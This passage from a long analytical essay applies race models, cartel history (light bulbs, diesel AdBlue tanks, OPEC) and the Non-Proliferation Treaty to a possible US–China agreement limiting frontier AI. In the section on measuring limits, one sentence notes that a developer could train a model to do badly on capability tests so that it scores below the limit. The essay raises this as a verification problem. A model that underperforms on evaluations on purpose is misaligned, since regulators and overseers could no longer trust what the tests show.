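Stafford and Trager also consider cases where one side can't observe the other. If the laggard can do research in secret, the pact sometimes survives, because research is expensive, an accident would expose it, and the laggard receives the leader's older discoveries anyway. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can instead promise to share one at regular intervals. But a leader that goes long enough without a discovery will have nothing left to share, and the laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating. The pact can then collapse even though nobody has broken it, as in Green and Porter's model of cartels.

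The leader in the pact keeps working towards transformative AI, so the pact is not a restraint club. It is closer to what the club's members might offer an outsider in return for staying away from the frontier. It also suggests that a deal would be difficult with outsiders so close behind the members that they would refuse any offer, or so far behind that the members would see no reason to keep one. A club that had paused would have the further problem that its members would make few new discoveries, so everything they shared would help the outsider catch up.

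### What rivals know about each other

Inspections would show each country how advanced the other is, and that knowledge can make a race safer or more dangerous. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states that choose how much safety to give up for speed. The winner uses the technology and may cause a disaster that harms both. Who wins depends partly on luck, and Emery-Xu and colleagues call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory very likely.

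The model compares three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both know both. Ignorance is never more dangerous than private knowledge, because a state that can't tell whether it is ahead has less reason to sacrifice safety. When both capabilities are public, states that discover a wide gap compete less, but those that find they are close sacrifice safety to win. On balance, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive.

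In the extreme case, the better performer always wins. The capability gap is measured on a scale where full safety reduces a country's capability by one unit. If a country values a safe victory by its rival a tenth as much as its own, the leader takes no risks when the gap is 0.9 or more. The chance of disaster is 50% with a gap of 0.45 and 90% with a gap of 0.09.

The American missile programme of the late 1950s shows how private knowledge can be dangerous. The United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible disclosure might have prevented the rush.

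Roussel and colleagues also find that close rivals are the most likely to race, unless both think a loss of control would be extremely harmful. In their model, uncertainty about whether superintelligence is achievable makes a pause more attractive, because neither state can be confident of winning. Inspections could therefore become riskier as the technology matures, because if an agreement collapsed late, each country might know that its rival was close and that a small lead would be decisive.

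None of this is a reason to avoid inspections altogether, because the states in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model have no agreement to police. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, joint restraint at intermediate levels of danger lasts only if each developer sees the other's progress within a certain time. Suppose the agreed pace is half of full speed and the delay is six months. A developer that cheats by going at full speed gains three months' worth of full-speed progress before its rival reacts, and keeps that lead while both race. Outside evaluators working inside each developer could shorten the delay.

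Faster detection can also backfire when trust is limited. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. Neither can be sure that the other is rational enough ever to stop. At intermediate levels of trust, both might stop immediately. But if detection improves somewhat, each would rather keep going until it sees the other stop, so the early halt is no longer an equilibrium. Even faster detection restores that equilibrium, because a firm that stops can then expect its rival to follow almost at once.

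### More than two players

*Racing to Ruin* also has a result that extends to three or more firms. If every firm can see immediately when another stops, none will go beyond the point at which a firm would stop even if its rivals stood still. A firm that stops there knows that the others will notice and face the same choice, until only one is still advancing, and it will prefer to stop too. The argument assumes that every firm fears the same disaster and observes the others perfectly. It also assumes that the firms start level, so it does not cover an outsider that catches up while the others hold back.

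Gan's model has no outsider either, and Roussel and colleagues limit theirs to two states on the grounds that computing infrastructure and talent are concentrated. But Gan's simplest catch-up formula can be applied to a third country. Suppose that country's initial gap is twice the follower's, its research is half as fast and it can copy just as easily. If both members halt, it reaches their level in about 21 months, compared with twelve for the follower. Growing compute would shorten both times.

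Most of that speed comes from copying. Halving the outsider's copying rate delays its arrival to about month 33, while halving its own research speed again delays it only to about month 26. In this example, guarding methods and results would protect the members for longer than slowing the outsider's own research by the same proportion. Even the latest of these arrivals comes before the end of Gan's 36-month pause, so the agreement could unravel early if the members can predict the arrival.

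## The record of price and output cartels

The formal models show which conditions an agreement needs, but not which of those conditions usually fail. Price and output cartels offer some evidence, because most of them also had to last without a court to enforce their terms.

Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 review used large samples of cartels and 19 detailed histories of single industries, from Swedish beer to diamonds, that cover 50 separate cartel episodes. The large samples were of cartels that competition authorities had prosecuted, international and national cartels from times and places where they were legal, and export cartels that governments had exempted from the law.

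### How long cartels last

The average cartel lifespan in the large samples ranges from 3.7 to 10 years, and is about five years across all the studies. Of 42 international cartels that American or European authorities prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only a year, and about twice as many lasted four to six years. Depending on the sample, between 12% and 37% of cartels survived for ten years or more, and the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before its first breakdown. For comparison, about 62% of new American firms leave their industry within five years.

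If a cartel's chance of ending is the same every year, an average life of five years implies a chance of about 20% per year. This is the figure used earlier for the yearly chance that an agreement ends for reasons unrelated to cheating.

These averages are rough because of how researchers find out about cartels. A prosecution reveals a cartel but also ends it, so its recorded life is shorter than it might have been. But a cartel that collapses within months may never attract attention, which makes the average too high. The most successful secret cartels may not appear in any sample. War also distorts the figures. Suslow's 71 cartel episodes from between the world wars lasted 8.3 years on average, but the 28 that the Second World War did not cut short averaged 3.7 years.

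No competition authority could prosecute the United States and China, so legal cartels may be a better guide than illegal ones. The longest average lifespan, ten years, comes from 40 Japanese export cartels. But the Japanese government actively supported those cartels, and a US–China agreement to limit AI would have no such backer.

### What ends them

In the 19 industry histories, entry by outsiders was the main cause of breakdown in just over a third of the 50 episodes. Bargaining problems, such as disputes over how to divide sales when conditions changed, ended about a quarter. War accounted for 15% and legal action for slightly more than 10%. Only three episodes ended because of cheating.

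Levenstein and Suslow therefore rank entry and bargaining ahead of cheating. Their ranking has less support in the large samples of international cartels that Paul Eckbo, James Griffin and Suslow had compiled.

| Sample | Episodes | Cheating and disagreement | Entry and substitute products | War, politics and other outside shocks | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eckbo, first sample | 23 | 10 | 6 | 7 | – |
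| Eckbo, second sample | 29 | 17 | 12 | – | – |
| Griffin | 54 | 18 | 18 | 27 | Counted under outside shocks |
| Suslow | 71 | 17 | 11 | 30 | 13 |

Griffin listed more than one cause for some cartels, so his figures add up to more than 54. Cheating and disagreement, taken together, are at least as common as entry in every sample. But this combined category includes both secret violations and open quarrels over market shares, which the histories separate. The histories probably give the better account of causes, though they cover few industries and tend to over-represent cartels that lasted long enough to leave good records.

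Successful cartels put a lot of effort into preventing cheating, so the low count for cheating doesn't mean it was a minor problem. Seven of the 19 industries sold through a joint agency, which took pricing out of the members' hands. Two governments would find it much harder to run their AI development through a joint agency, so cheating could be a bigger threat to them than it was to these firms.

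Cartel members sometimes find it easier to agree as they gain experience, but entry becomes more likely over time because outsiders have had longer to respond. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed a working cartel in 1894. Their next one, formed in 1906, lasted fifty years. An agreement to limit frontier AI might likewise face its worst disputes over terms early and its worst trouble with outsiders later.

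Unpredictable markets also shorten cartels' lives. Suslow found that uncertainty about demand affected how long cartels lasted more than the structure of the industry or the organisation of the cartel did. In Britain, cartels were most common in industries with moderate growth, possibly because very rapid growth creates uncertainty and attracts newcomers. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that growth helps collusion, but they assume a steady rate, and AI is unlikely to grow steadily.

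A cartel member may break an agreement when its partners lose the ability to punish it. The American company Dow Chemical had agreed to leave certain export markets for bromine compounds to German producers. When war stopped the Germans from exporting, Dow knew they could no longer retaliate and began selling in those markets.

### Compensation and punishment

In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2010) studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. The cartels lasted 8.1 years on average.

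| What ended the cartel | Cartels | Average life (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation prompted by a whistleblower or another source | 29 | 8.2 |
| A member's application for amnesty | 17 | 10.3 |
| Investigation of another cartel | 13 | 8.8 |
| Growth of outside producers | 7 | 6.4 |
| Customer complaint | 7 | 4.0 |
| Cheating | 6 | 7.7 |
| Unknown | 2 | 4.5 |

Levenstein and Suslow followed each cartel year by year (654 cartel-years in total) and estimated how various features multiplied its risk of breaking up in a given year. They analysed "natural deaths" separately from break-ups that the authorities caused. They counted break-ups through amnesty applications as natural, because a firm that confesses has decided that the cartel is no longer worth keeping.

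A third of the cartels had a compensation scheme. In the vitamin A cartel, for example, a producer that ended the year well above its quota had to buy vitamins from the others to make up their shortfall. In any given year, cartels with such a scheme had an 86% lower risk of natural death than those without one. The 19% of cartels that had retaliated against a member had about four times the risk of those that had not. In other versions of the analysis, the result for compensation barely changes, but the estimate for retaliation falls to between 2.5 and 3.6 times the risk and in one version is not statistically significant.

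Punishment might cause cartels to break up, or it might be a sign that they were already in trouble. The data can't separate the two, because they record whether a cartel ever punished a member but not when. Suppose 20 cartels out of 100 are quarrelling and each has a 25% chance of breaking up each year, while the other 80 each have a 4% chance. If three-quarters of the quarrelling cartels punish a member and only one in twenty of the others does, the cartels that punish will break up almost four times as often as those that don't, even if punishment has no effect.

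The case of the European makers of insulated heating pipes suggests that punishment in a cartel results at least partly from an underlying dispute about its terms. One producer, Løgstør, rejected the terms proposed by the industry leader, ABB. Prices in major markets then fell by 20%, though the producers kept meeting. A price war could not settle the dispute by itself.

These results also don't show that threats are useless. Almost every cartel in the sample could threaten to retaliate, and members never have to carry out a threat that works. The results on compensation schemes are similarly hard to interpret, because members that trust each other are more likely to set one up, and the trust itself may keep the cartel together.

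Even so, a restraint club would benefit from agreeing in advance on how to correct small violations. A member that used more compute than its limit allowed could accept a lower limit the following year or transfer chips to the other member. These remedies would work much better for an overrun by a careless company than for a secret project that had already produced a stronger model, because the violator would keep the model.

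Cartels that used a trade association had a 78% lower risk of ending without intervention by the authorities, probably because the association gave members a place to communicate and settle disputes. American sugar refiners in the 1920s and 1930s used their trade body, the Sugar Institute, as a kind of court where an accused firm could try to prove its innocence. But trade associations also made the authorities about two and a half times as likely to break up a cartel. Two governments could set up a permanent joint office without that risk.

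The study supports the theory's claim that impatience undermines cooperation. Cartels with a member that earned too little to cover its interest payments had more than three times the usual risk of collapsing without antitrust intervention, while market interest rates had no measurable effect. A government that feared losing power or losing a war might be similarly impatient, even if it could borrow cheaply.

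### Price wars on the railways

The Joint Executive Committee, which American railways formed in 1879, set rates for freight from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. Economists have used it more than any other cartel to test Green and Porter's theory that price wars can hold a cartel together.

In a 1983 study, Robert Porter analysed the committee's grain rates and shipments over 328 weeks between 1880 and 1886. He accounted for the months when ships on the Great Lakes competed with the railways, and for the arrival of new lines, and looked for price shifts that demand and costs could not explain. He found that the railways switched between cooperation and price wars. Rates were about 66% higher in cooperative periods, and shipments about a third lower.

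It is less clear whether the price wars kept the cartel alive. The economist Paul MacAvoy argued in 1965 that the railway cartels had failed because they could not prevent cheating. The committee was the least stable cartel in the Levenstein and Suslow review, with three episodes that lasted 1.7 years on average. Customers learned to exploit the price wars, and grain brokers regularly stored their goods in Chicago until the next one.

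Levenstein and Suslow conclude that an actual price war, as opposed to the threat of one, is rarely a sign of a successful cartel. More successful cartels responded to violations in ways that cost them less. The sugar refiners usually ignored violations or matched them, and bromine producers negotiated payments from the firm at fault. Judging by this record, a US–China agreement that broke down repeatedly would more likely be failing than working as Green and Porter describe.

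### Fighting newcomers

In a 1997 study, Fiona Scott Morton examined 47 attempts by newcomers to enter the routes of British shipping cartels between 1879 and 1929. The cartels admitted some newcomers peacefully and fought others by cutting rates. A typical price war lasted about three months and halved the rates to the ports the newcomer served, though some ended within two days and others lasted a year.

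The cartels deterred smaller and financially weaker newcomers. They may have chosen to fight the companies they expected to beat, so their success doesn't show that they could have stopped a stronger one. A later study by Joel Podolny and Scott Morton found that cartels were more likely to accept newcomers whose owners had high social status. Similarly, members of a restraint club might treat a friendly country more gently than a hostile one, even if both were equally close to the frontier.

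Powerful newcomers can end a cartel quickly. Chinese producers increased their share of the world market for vitamin B6 from 3% in 1991 to 48% in 1993. By the first half of 1994 the members of the B6 cartel had recognised that their agreement was no longer viable, and they gave it up. In the nineteenth century, American salt producers tried many ways to fix prices, some with help from state governments, but each attempt collapsed within a year or two because others could too easily start producing salt.

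Of the 81 cartels in the later Levenstein and Suslow study, 36% took deliberate steps against outsiders, such as refusing to license technology, buying up rivals or starting targeted price wars. It is unclear whether this helped. The study's text describes these cartels as somewhat less likely to break up, but in its estimates their risk of natural death is about twice that of the others. Most of the estimates are too imprecise to rule out no effect. Cartels are also most likely to take such steps when outsiders already threaten them.

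### Cartels with two members

The 81 cartels had between 2 and 35 members, with an average of 7.4. Levenstein and Suslow found that the number of members had no significant effect on how long a cartel lasted, although in theory collusion becomes harder as membership grows. An older American study by Richard Posner found that 64% of cartels with more than ten members had lasted at least six years, compared with 52% of smaller ones.

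These figures are consistent with the theory. Many of the large cartels relied on a trade association, and two or three firms may be able to keep prices high without an explicit agreement that anyone could discover. Neither the 2006 review nor the later study reports separate results for two-firm cartels, so their averages can't be applied directly to an agreement between two states.

One pair of cases suggests that a cartel of two can do well if it faces no outsiders. The French company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to a cartel in methionine, an additive for animal feed, and to another in methylglucamine, a chemical used in medicines. While under investigation over vitamins, it confessed to the methionine cartel in return for leniency but did not mention the other. The methionine cartel already had little effect on prices because Monsanto, a large producer, had refused to join. The two members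 of the methylglucamine cartel controlled the entire world market, so Rhône-Poulenc still had reason to keep that cartel secret.

### OPEC, a cartel of states

The oil cartel OPEC resembles the restraint club more closely in that its members are states. It began to assign formal production quotas in 1982. Colgan, in *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, found that OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96% of the time between then and 2009. On average, the nine main members produced 10% more than they had agreed to, an excess of 1.8 million barrels a day. According to Ibrahim, spare production capacity was the main cause of cheating between 2000 and 2012. A restraint club that kept large data centres in reserve to deter outsiders might encourage cheating in the same way.

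Colgan considers the cheating less important than the quotas themselves, which he thinks were too generous to restrain anyone. Countries' output grew about as fast in the five years after they joined OPEC as in the five years before. Members also did not produce less than comparable countries outside the organisation. In *OPEC the phantom menace*, an article for Good Authority, he adds that production did not change in response to quota changes. He suggests that members value OPEC mainly for its political benefits, such as prestige.

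Other economists disagree. *Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2017) estimates that OPEC's market power wasted between $105 billion and $163 billion from 1970 to 2014 by shifting production from cheap oil fields to expensive ones. This suggests that at least some members held back output. The two views are partly compatible, because Colgan accepts that OPEC had a major effect in 1973 and that Saudi Arabia probably has some market power of its own.

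An AI agreement could be ineffective in the same way. If the United States and China set a limit that neither expected to reach for several years, both could comply and enjoy the credit without slowing down. Inspectors would find no violations, and judging whether the limit had any effect would require estimating how far each country would have advanced without it.

High oil prices and new drilling methods also brought in competitors that OPEC could not easily stop. American companies learned to extract oil from shale, and US crude production rose from about 5 million barrels a day in 2008 to more than 9 million in 2015. In November 2014 OPEC chose not to cut its output to support the price, which fell from over $100 a barrel that summer to below $30 in early 2016. The low prices bankrupted many shale companies, but the survivors cut their costs, and American production later reached new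 records. OPEC's members needed more partners to have the same influence, and at the end of 2016 they joined with Russia and other producers in a wider group, now called OPEC+, to restrict output.

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) left both groups on 1 May 2026, after 59 years in OPEC. By September it was producing 3.9 million barrels of crude a day, 470,000 more than its last quota, according to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). Its departure could reduce OPEC's share of world crude production from 35% to 31%, according to US government figures in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026).

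Quotas were probably not the only reason the UAE left OPEC. *The Real Politics Behind UAE’s OPEC Exit* (Atkinson, 2026) points to years of growing political tension. *Объединенные Арабские Эмираты объявили о выходе из ОПЕК* (2026), a report in the Russian trade journal Внешнеэкономические связи, mentions the UAE's complaint that its Arab allies had not protected it well enough from Iranian attacks.

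The other members' recent output is poor evidence of whether they are complying. MEED's *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026) explains that most Gulf producers are well below their targets because the Iran war has disrupted their exports. Waters's *OPEC+ delays decision on production quotas* reports that OPEC+ has delayed a review of its members' production capacity and put off a decision on future quotas until June 2027. Such reviews are contentious because a country that has invested in more capacity will expect a larger quota. The United States and China would face a similar dispute if one built data centres faster than the other while their agreement was in force.

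## Cases in which companies agreed to hold back a technology

A restraint club would limit how far a technology may advance, rather than how much its members sell, as OPEC does. Light bulb makers and German makers of diesel cars once had agreements to limit technology in this way. American carmakers faced similar accusations over pollution controls but never admitted them. All three cases led to government investigations or lawsuits. Because these cases leave out agreements that stayed secret, we can't use them to estimate how often companies succeed in holding a technology back.

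### Light bulbs that lasted 1,000 hours

In 1924 the world's main bulb makers, including Osram of Germany and Philips of the Netherlands, met in Geneva and formed the Phoebus cartel. It divided the world into sales territories and set the life of a household bulb at 1,000 hours. Bulbs had commonly lasted 1,500 to 2,000 hours before that, according to EC&M's *Lightbulb Cartel a Dark Spot in Lighting History*.

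The members had an incentive to cheat. If all bulbs burned out sooner, every maker would sell more, but a maker whose bulbs lasted longer than its rivals' could take their customers. Each factory therefore had to send samples to a laboratory in Switzerland and pay a fine if they lasted much longer or shorter than the standard. A table from 1929 set the fines in Swiss francs according to the number of excess hours.

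At normal voltage, a 1,000-hour test takes about six weeks. Members could hardly evade such tests for long, because a longer-lasting bulb wins customers only once it is on sale, when any rival can buy one and test it.

Members could still exploit the details by selling bulbs designed for a higher voltage than the customer's supply, which last longer but give less light. Anton Philips, the head of Philips, complained to another cartel executive that members were "paying no attention to voltages" and supplying long-lived lamps again. Even so, the average life of members' bulbs fell from 1,800 hours to 1,205, according to Markus Krajewski's article *The Great Lightbulb Conspiracy* (2014), so they largely complied.

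Fines let a cartel punish a violation without breaking up. With the payoffs used earlier, a member gains 2 (D−C) by cheating for a year. If the laboratory caught half of all violations, a fine of 4 would on average cancel that gain, however little the member cared about the future.

No court would have enforced the fines, so members would pay only if staying in the agreement was worth it. Membership gave them protected markets and access to each other's technology. The *Monograph of the electrical industry*, which describes the agreement while it was in force, mentions an "unlimited mutual exchange of inventions and experience". The United States and China share much less AI technology, so expulsion from an agreement to limit AI would do them little harm beyond restarting the race. They could give each other more to lose by adding joint safety research or chip supplies to the agreement.

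The cartel could not fine companies that had never joined. Small Japanese workshops exported cheap bulbs, and Scandinavian cooperatives opened their own factory, Luma, in the early 1930s. *The Electric-Lamp Industry* (Bright, 1949) describes the rise of Japanese competition in the American market after 1927. These outsiders competed mainly on price, so they weakened the cartel's hold on the market more than they challenged its technical standard.

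The members intended the agreement to last until 1955, but the Second World War made coordination impossible and ended it after about 15 years, which is still three times the average life of a cartel.

Historians and officials disagree about how much the limit held back bulb technology. A longer-lasting bulb gives less light for the same electricity, so the longest life is not necessarily best for customers. In *United States v. General Electric Co* in 1949, the American judge Forman ruled that General Electric had broken antitrust law, and found that profit was its main consideration in choosing how long bulbs should last. Two years later, a British commission dismissed the charge of planned obsolescence because it considered 1,000 hours a reasonable compromise. An older version of Wikipedia's *Phoebus cartel* cites the commission's report as evidence that makers already designed bulbs for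 1,000 hours before the agreement. If so, the cartel changed less than its critics believe, though that is hard to reconcile with the fall in bulbs' average life.

### Pollution controls on American cars

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the federal government had encouraged the carmakers to work together on pollution-control devices, but the suit accused them of having used that cooperation since 1953 to delay them.

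The alleged agreement set no numerical limit. According to the court opinion in *United States v. Automobile* (vLex), the government accused the companies of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing the equipment, and in buying patents for it from others. Private plaintiffs in later suits pointed to a 1955 agreement under which the carmakers licensed their patents to each other, according to *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (Hall Approved).

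Sharing patents can discourage a race without any inspections, because a company that invents a better device gains little from it if its rivals can use the invention too. If the same rule lowered the payoff from cheating in a restraint club from 5 to 3.2, the critical discount factor would fall from 0.5 to 0.09, so even a very impatient member would comply. But patents are public, and a government could train a forbidden AI system and keep it secret.

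A carmaker that left out pollution devices would also lose few sales, because the devices make a car more expensive and mostly benefit people other than the buyer. The greater danger for all the carmakers was that one of them would prove a device worked, since regulators could then require it on every car.

Outside manufacturers cut short the carmakers' delay in California. State law required exhaust devices on new cars once the state had certified at least two, and the carmakers said theirs would not be ready before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state certified four devices from independent manufacturers, and the carmakers soon announced that they could equip their 1966 models after all. The independent devices put pressure on the carmakers because the state could require exhaust devices on new cars. A third country with a frontier AI system would put pressure on the United States and China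 even without such a law.

The Justice Department and the companies negotiated for eight months and settled through a consent decree, which has the force of a court order. The court approved it in October 1969. The companies paid no fine and admitted nothing. The decree prohibited them from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981).

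In 1981 the court withdrew its approval of a deal to let these restrictions lapse, because the department had not explained the change publicly as the law required. A year later it approved a modified version, again without a trial (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, *Modified Final Judgment*, 1982).

Nobody ever proved that the alleged conspiracy existed or how long it delayed the technology. The private plaintiffs conceded that their lawsuit did not depend on any specific delay or on any plot to stop outside manufacturers. The case therefore mainly shows how rivals might hold back a technology without an explicit limit, and is weak evidence that they can do so for long.

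### Tanks for cleaning diesel exhaust

The evidence on the German carmakers is much better, because their engineers kept notes and the companies admitted taking part. The case concerned a system that sprays a urea solution, AdBlue, into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, a group of poisonous gases. The carmakers wanted owners to refill the AdBlue tank only at the annual service, so the size of the tank limited how much exhaust a car could clean.

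From June 2009 to October 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their cars' tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that helps clean diesel exhaust, and the distance a car could travel between refills, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021). The companies also exchanged estimates of how much AdBlue their cars would use. The Commission took no action over some other cooperation between them, such as a standard filler neck for the tanks, because it saw no sign that this made exhaust cleaning less effective.

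*Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024) estimates what a larger tank would have cost. The average tank held 16 litres, about 13 fewer than a car needed to meet the European emissions limit on the road. At €42 a litre, a large enough tank would have added about €550 to the cost of a car. Buyers also valued the boot space it would have taken up at €231. A carmaker that broke the agreement by fitting larger tanks would therefore have earned less on its cars, whereas a firm that undercuts a price cartel normally earns more.

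Small tanks were already cheaper, but in Alé-Chilet and colleagues' model the companies still needed an agreement to use them because they risked punishment for polluting. Without an agreement, no company wanted to be the only one with very small tanks. Its rivals' small tanks didn't help its sales, since they made the rivals' cars cheaper and roomier. If it still preferred that all of them use small tanks, it must have expected a lower penalty when the others did the same.

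Alé-Chilet and colleagues give three reasons why companies that break the rules together might expect smaller penalties. Companies caught together share the damage to their reputations, and a government may hesitate to punish a whole national industry. A rival that is also violating the rules has less reason to report anyone. And a regulator that compares one company's cars with another's will see nothing unusual. The researchers estimate that acting jointly lowered the three companies' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million, depending on what the companies would have done otherwise.

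The companies had no testing laboratory like the bulb makers', but their engineers met regularly, and any of them could measure the tank in a rival's finished car. The companies could also have excluded a violator from their joint research, though Alé-Chilet and colleagues had no data on whether they ever did.

In *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, a statement for BMW, Rebstock maintains that the company's tanks were well above the agreed sizes and that most of its cars had two. Rebstock also says that the Commission acknowledged this in its decision. BMW had an obvious interest in playing down the agreement, but if its account is right, the talks continued even though one of the three members ignored the limit for years.

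The 21 carmakers outside the cartel did not take advantage of its restraint. They also mostly fitted tanks that were too small, though the cartel's cars carried about 8% less AdBlue relative to the fuel they burned. In road tests, the cars emitted three times the legal limit on average. In one of Alé-Chilet and colleagues' scenarios, the whole industry would have met the limit without the cartel, and the outsiders followed the cartel in breaking it because small tanks were cheaper for them too. In another, the industry would have broken the limit anyway.

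The Commission found only that the companies had avoided competing to clean exhaust better than the law required. It did not accuse them of colluding to break emissions rules. Alé-Chilet and colleagues point out that national governments were responsible for enforcing those rules.

The agreement came to light after Volkswagen's separate scandal over software that cheated emissions tests. Commission officials inspected the companies' offices in October 2017, and Daimler applied for leniency, followed soon by Volkswagen. Both probably expected the investigation to uncover the agreement anyway. The Commission announced its penalties in July 2021. Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021) lists the reductions, which were in addition to a 20% reduction that every company received because the Commission had never before treated collusion on technical development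 as a cartel.

| Company | Further reduction | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Daimler | Full immunity for reporting the cartel | None (avoided about €727 million) |
| Volkswagen | 45% for cooperating, 10% for settling | €502.3 million |
| BMW | 10% for settling | €372.8 million |

### Whether a limit on AI could work in the same way

The bulb makers and the German carmakers both chose limits that were easy to measure, in hours and in litres. A cap on the compute used to train a model could also be set as a number. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second if training used 40% of that capacity. It would pass a cap of 10²⁶ operations after about 29 days.

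But another country could not work out this number just by using the finished model, and it might never get to use it. A company has to sell a long-lasting bulb to make money from it, whereas a government could keep a forbidden model to itself and use it for research or cyber operations. Checking a training cap therefore requires the access to chips and data centres that Scher and Thiergart describe, with the loss of secrecy this involves.

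A compute cap also limits capability less as training methods improve. By contrast, each additional litre in an AdBlue tank removed about 8 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, and that relationship was unlikely to change much from year to year. A developer could also stay under a training cap but improve its model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, much as the bulb makers used voltage to get round their limit.

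A limit on what models can do would avoid this problem, but abilities are harder to measure than hours or litres. A model's score depends on how testers question it and what tools they give it, and a developer could train it to do badly on the tests so that it scores below the limit.

The members' incentives matter as much as the measure. The carmakers could hold back fairly easily because customers would not have rewarded any of them for doing more. If advancing AI without restraint brings commercial and military advantages, a US–China agreement would be closer to the bulb cartel, which had to test its members' bulbs and fine violators. The stakes are also far higher, and even a fine many times larger than Volkswagen's would hardly deter a government that expected to gain a decisive lead by breaking the agreement.

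The US and Chinese governments could announce a limit on frontier AI openly and enforce it on their own companies, because its purpose would be to protect the public. The companies in these cases lacked that advantage because they were holding back improvements that the public would have wanted. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that the diesel agreement did between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion more harm than good, mainly through pollution, and regulators had every reason to break it up.

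They could even copy the rule that spared Daimler and offer immunity to the first company that reports a forbidden training run it took part in. That might expose a project shared between several companies, but few companies would use it to report a project their own government had ordered.

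## The US–Soviet precedent as a test of collusion theory

The United States and the Soviet Union competed in almost everything during the Cold War but worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, including their own allies. This is the closest historical precedent for two rival states keeping outsiders away from frontier AI.

The superpowers' main instrument was the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Ireland and other countries had called for such a treaty since the 1950s, according to Gibbons (2021), but the superpowers started drafting one only in the mid-1960s. The treaty recognized that some states already had nuclear weapons and barred those states from helping others get them. All other members promised not to seek nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, but kept the right to civilian nuclear energy.

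There are two common explanations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In one, the superpowers ran a cartel and coerced weaker states into following a rule they did not follow themselves. In the other, the treaty was a grand bargain, which most states accepted willingly in return for civilian technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) leans towards the bargain, because nobody could force most of the world to give up the right to build a bomb. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that neither arrangement would have worked alone.

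### Why coercion needs consent

Suppose ten countries could build a bomb. Nine would do so only if another of the ten did, and the tenth wants one whatever happens. If nobody stops the tenth, all ten end up armed. Stopping it costs the superpowers 1 unit a year, and the other nine then choose not to build one. But if five of the ten want a bomb whatever happens, the superpowers must stop all five, at a cost of 5 units a year, because a single success would lead the rest to follow. If preventing the bomb's spread is worth 3 units a year to the superpowers, they will do it in the first case but not in the second.

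The numbers are invented, but they illustrate Coe and Vaynman's argument. The superpowers can coerce a few determined states only if most others comply willingly. The others comply because they expect the superpowers to stop those few from getting the bomb, so giving it up won't leave them weaker than their neighbours.

Each superpower also needs the other's cooperation to exclude other countries. A country under pressure from Washington could ask Moscow for protection, and either superpower could gain by arming its own allies while its rival kept its allies unarmed. The superpowers therefore face a prisoner's dilemma over exclusion, as well as the free-rider problem that established firms face when they try to keep a newcomer out.

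Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s but still saw advantages in letting some clients have nuclear weapons. The superpowers changed their minds after France and China acquired the bomb and became much harder to manage. In the terms used for the restraint club, D had fallen. If it fell below C, neither superpower had much reason to cheat, and the case shows little about whether the threat of punishment can stop two states that are strongly tempted to cheat.

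### The evidence for collusion

Coe and Vaynman looked for collusion in the treaty negotiations and in how the superpowers enforced the treaty. They prefer "collusion" to "cooperation" because the two governments reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of other states. Both pressed reluctant countries to sign. Coe and Vaynman compiled a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and found support for the theory's predictions. In their account, neither superpower tried to help or protect a state that was seeking nuclear weapons.

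"Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime" concludes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its enforcement have substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, although earlier studies had found otherwise. This conclusion follows from the paper's theory and is harder to confirm than the collusion itself. If a government never starts a weapons programme because it expects both superpowers to oppose it, the superpowers have nothing to react to, so the greatest successes would be missing from the data. More than 30 states have explored nuclear weapons and only nine have them today, but some of the others may have stopped because of the cost or because an ally already protected them.

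The willing states may have gained little from the bargain. *Forum, No. 8* (Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2015) reviews a set of articles on the treaty's origins. One of them, by Dane Swango, finds that the promise of civilian technology mostly continued existing American policy, and that states outside the treaty could get similar help. The promise appealed mainly to countries without nuclear technology, the countries the US government worried about least. If Swango is right, Stafford and Trager's proposal to offer a laggard knowledge in exchange for restraint has a weaker precedent than it seems, and states may have joined mainly because they wanted their neighbours to stay without nuclear weapons.

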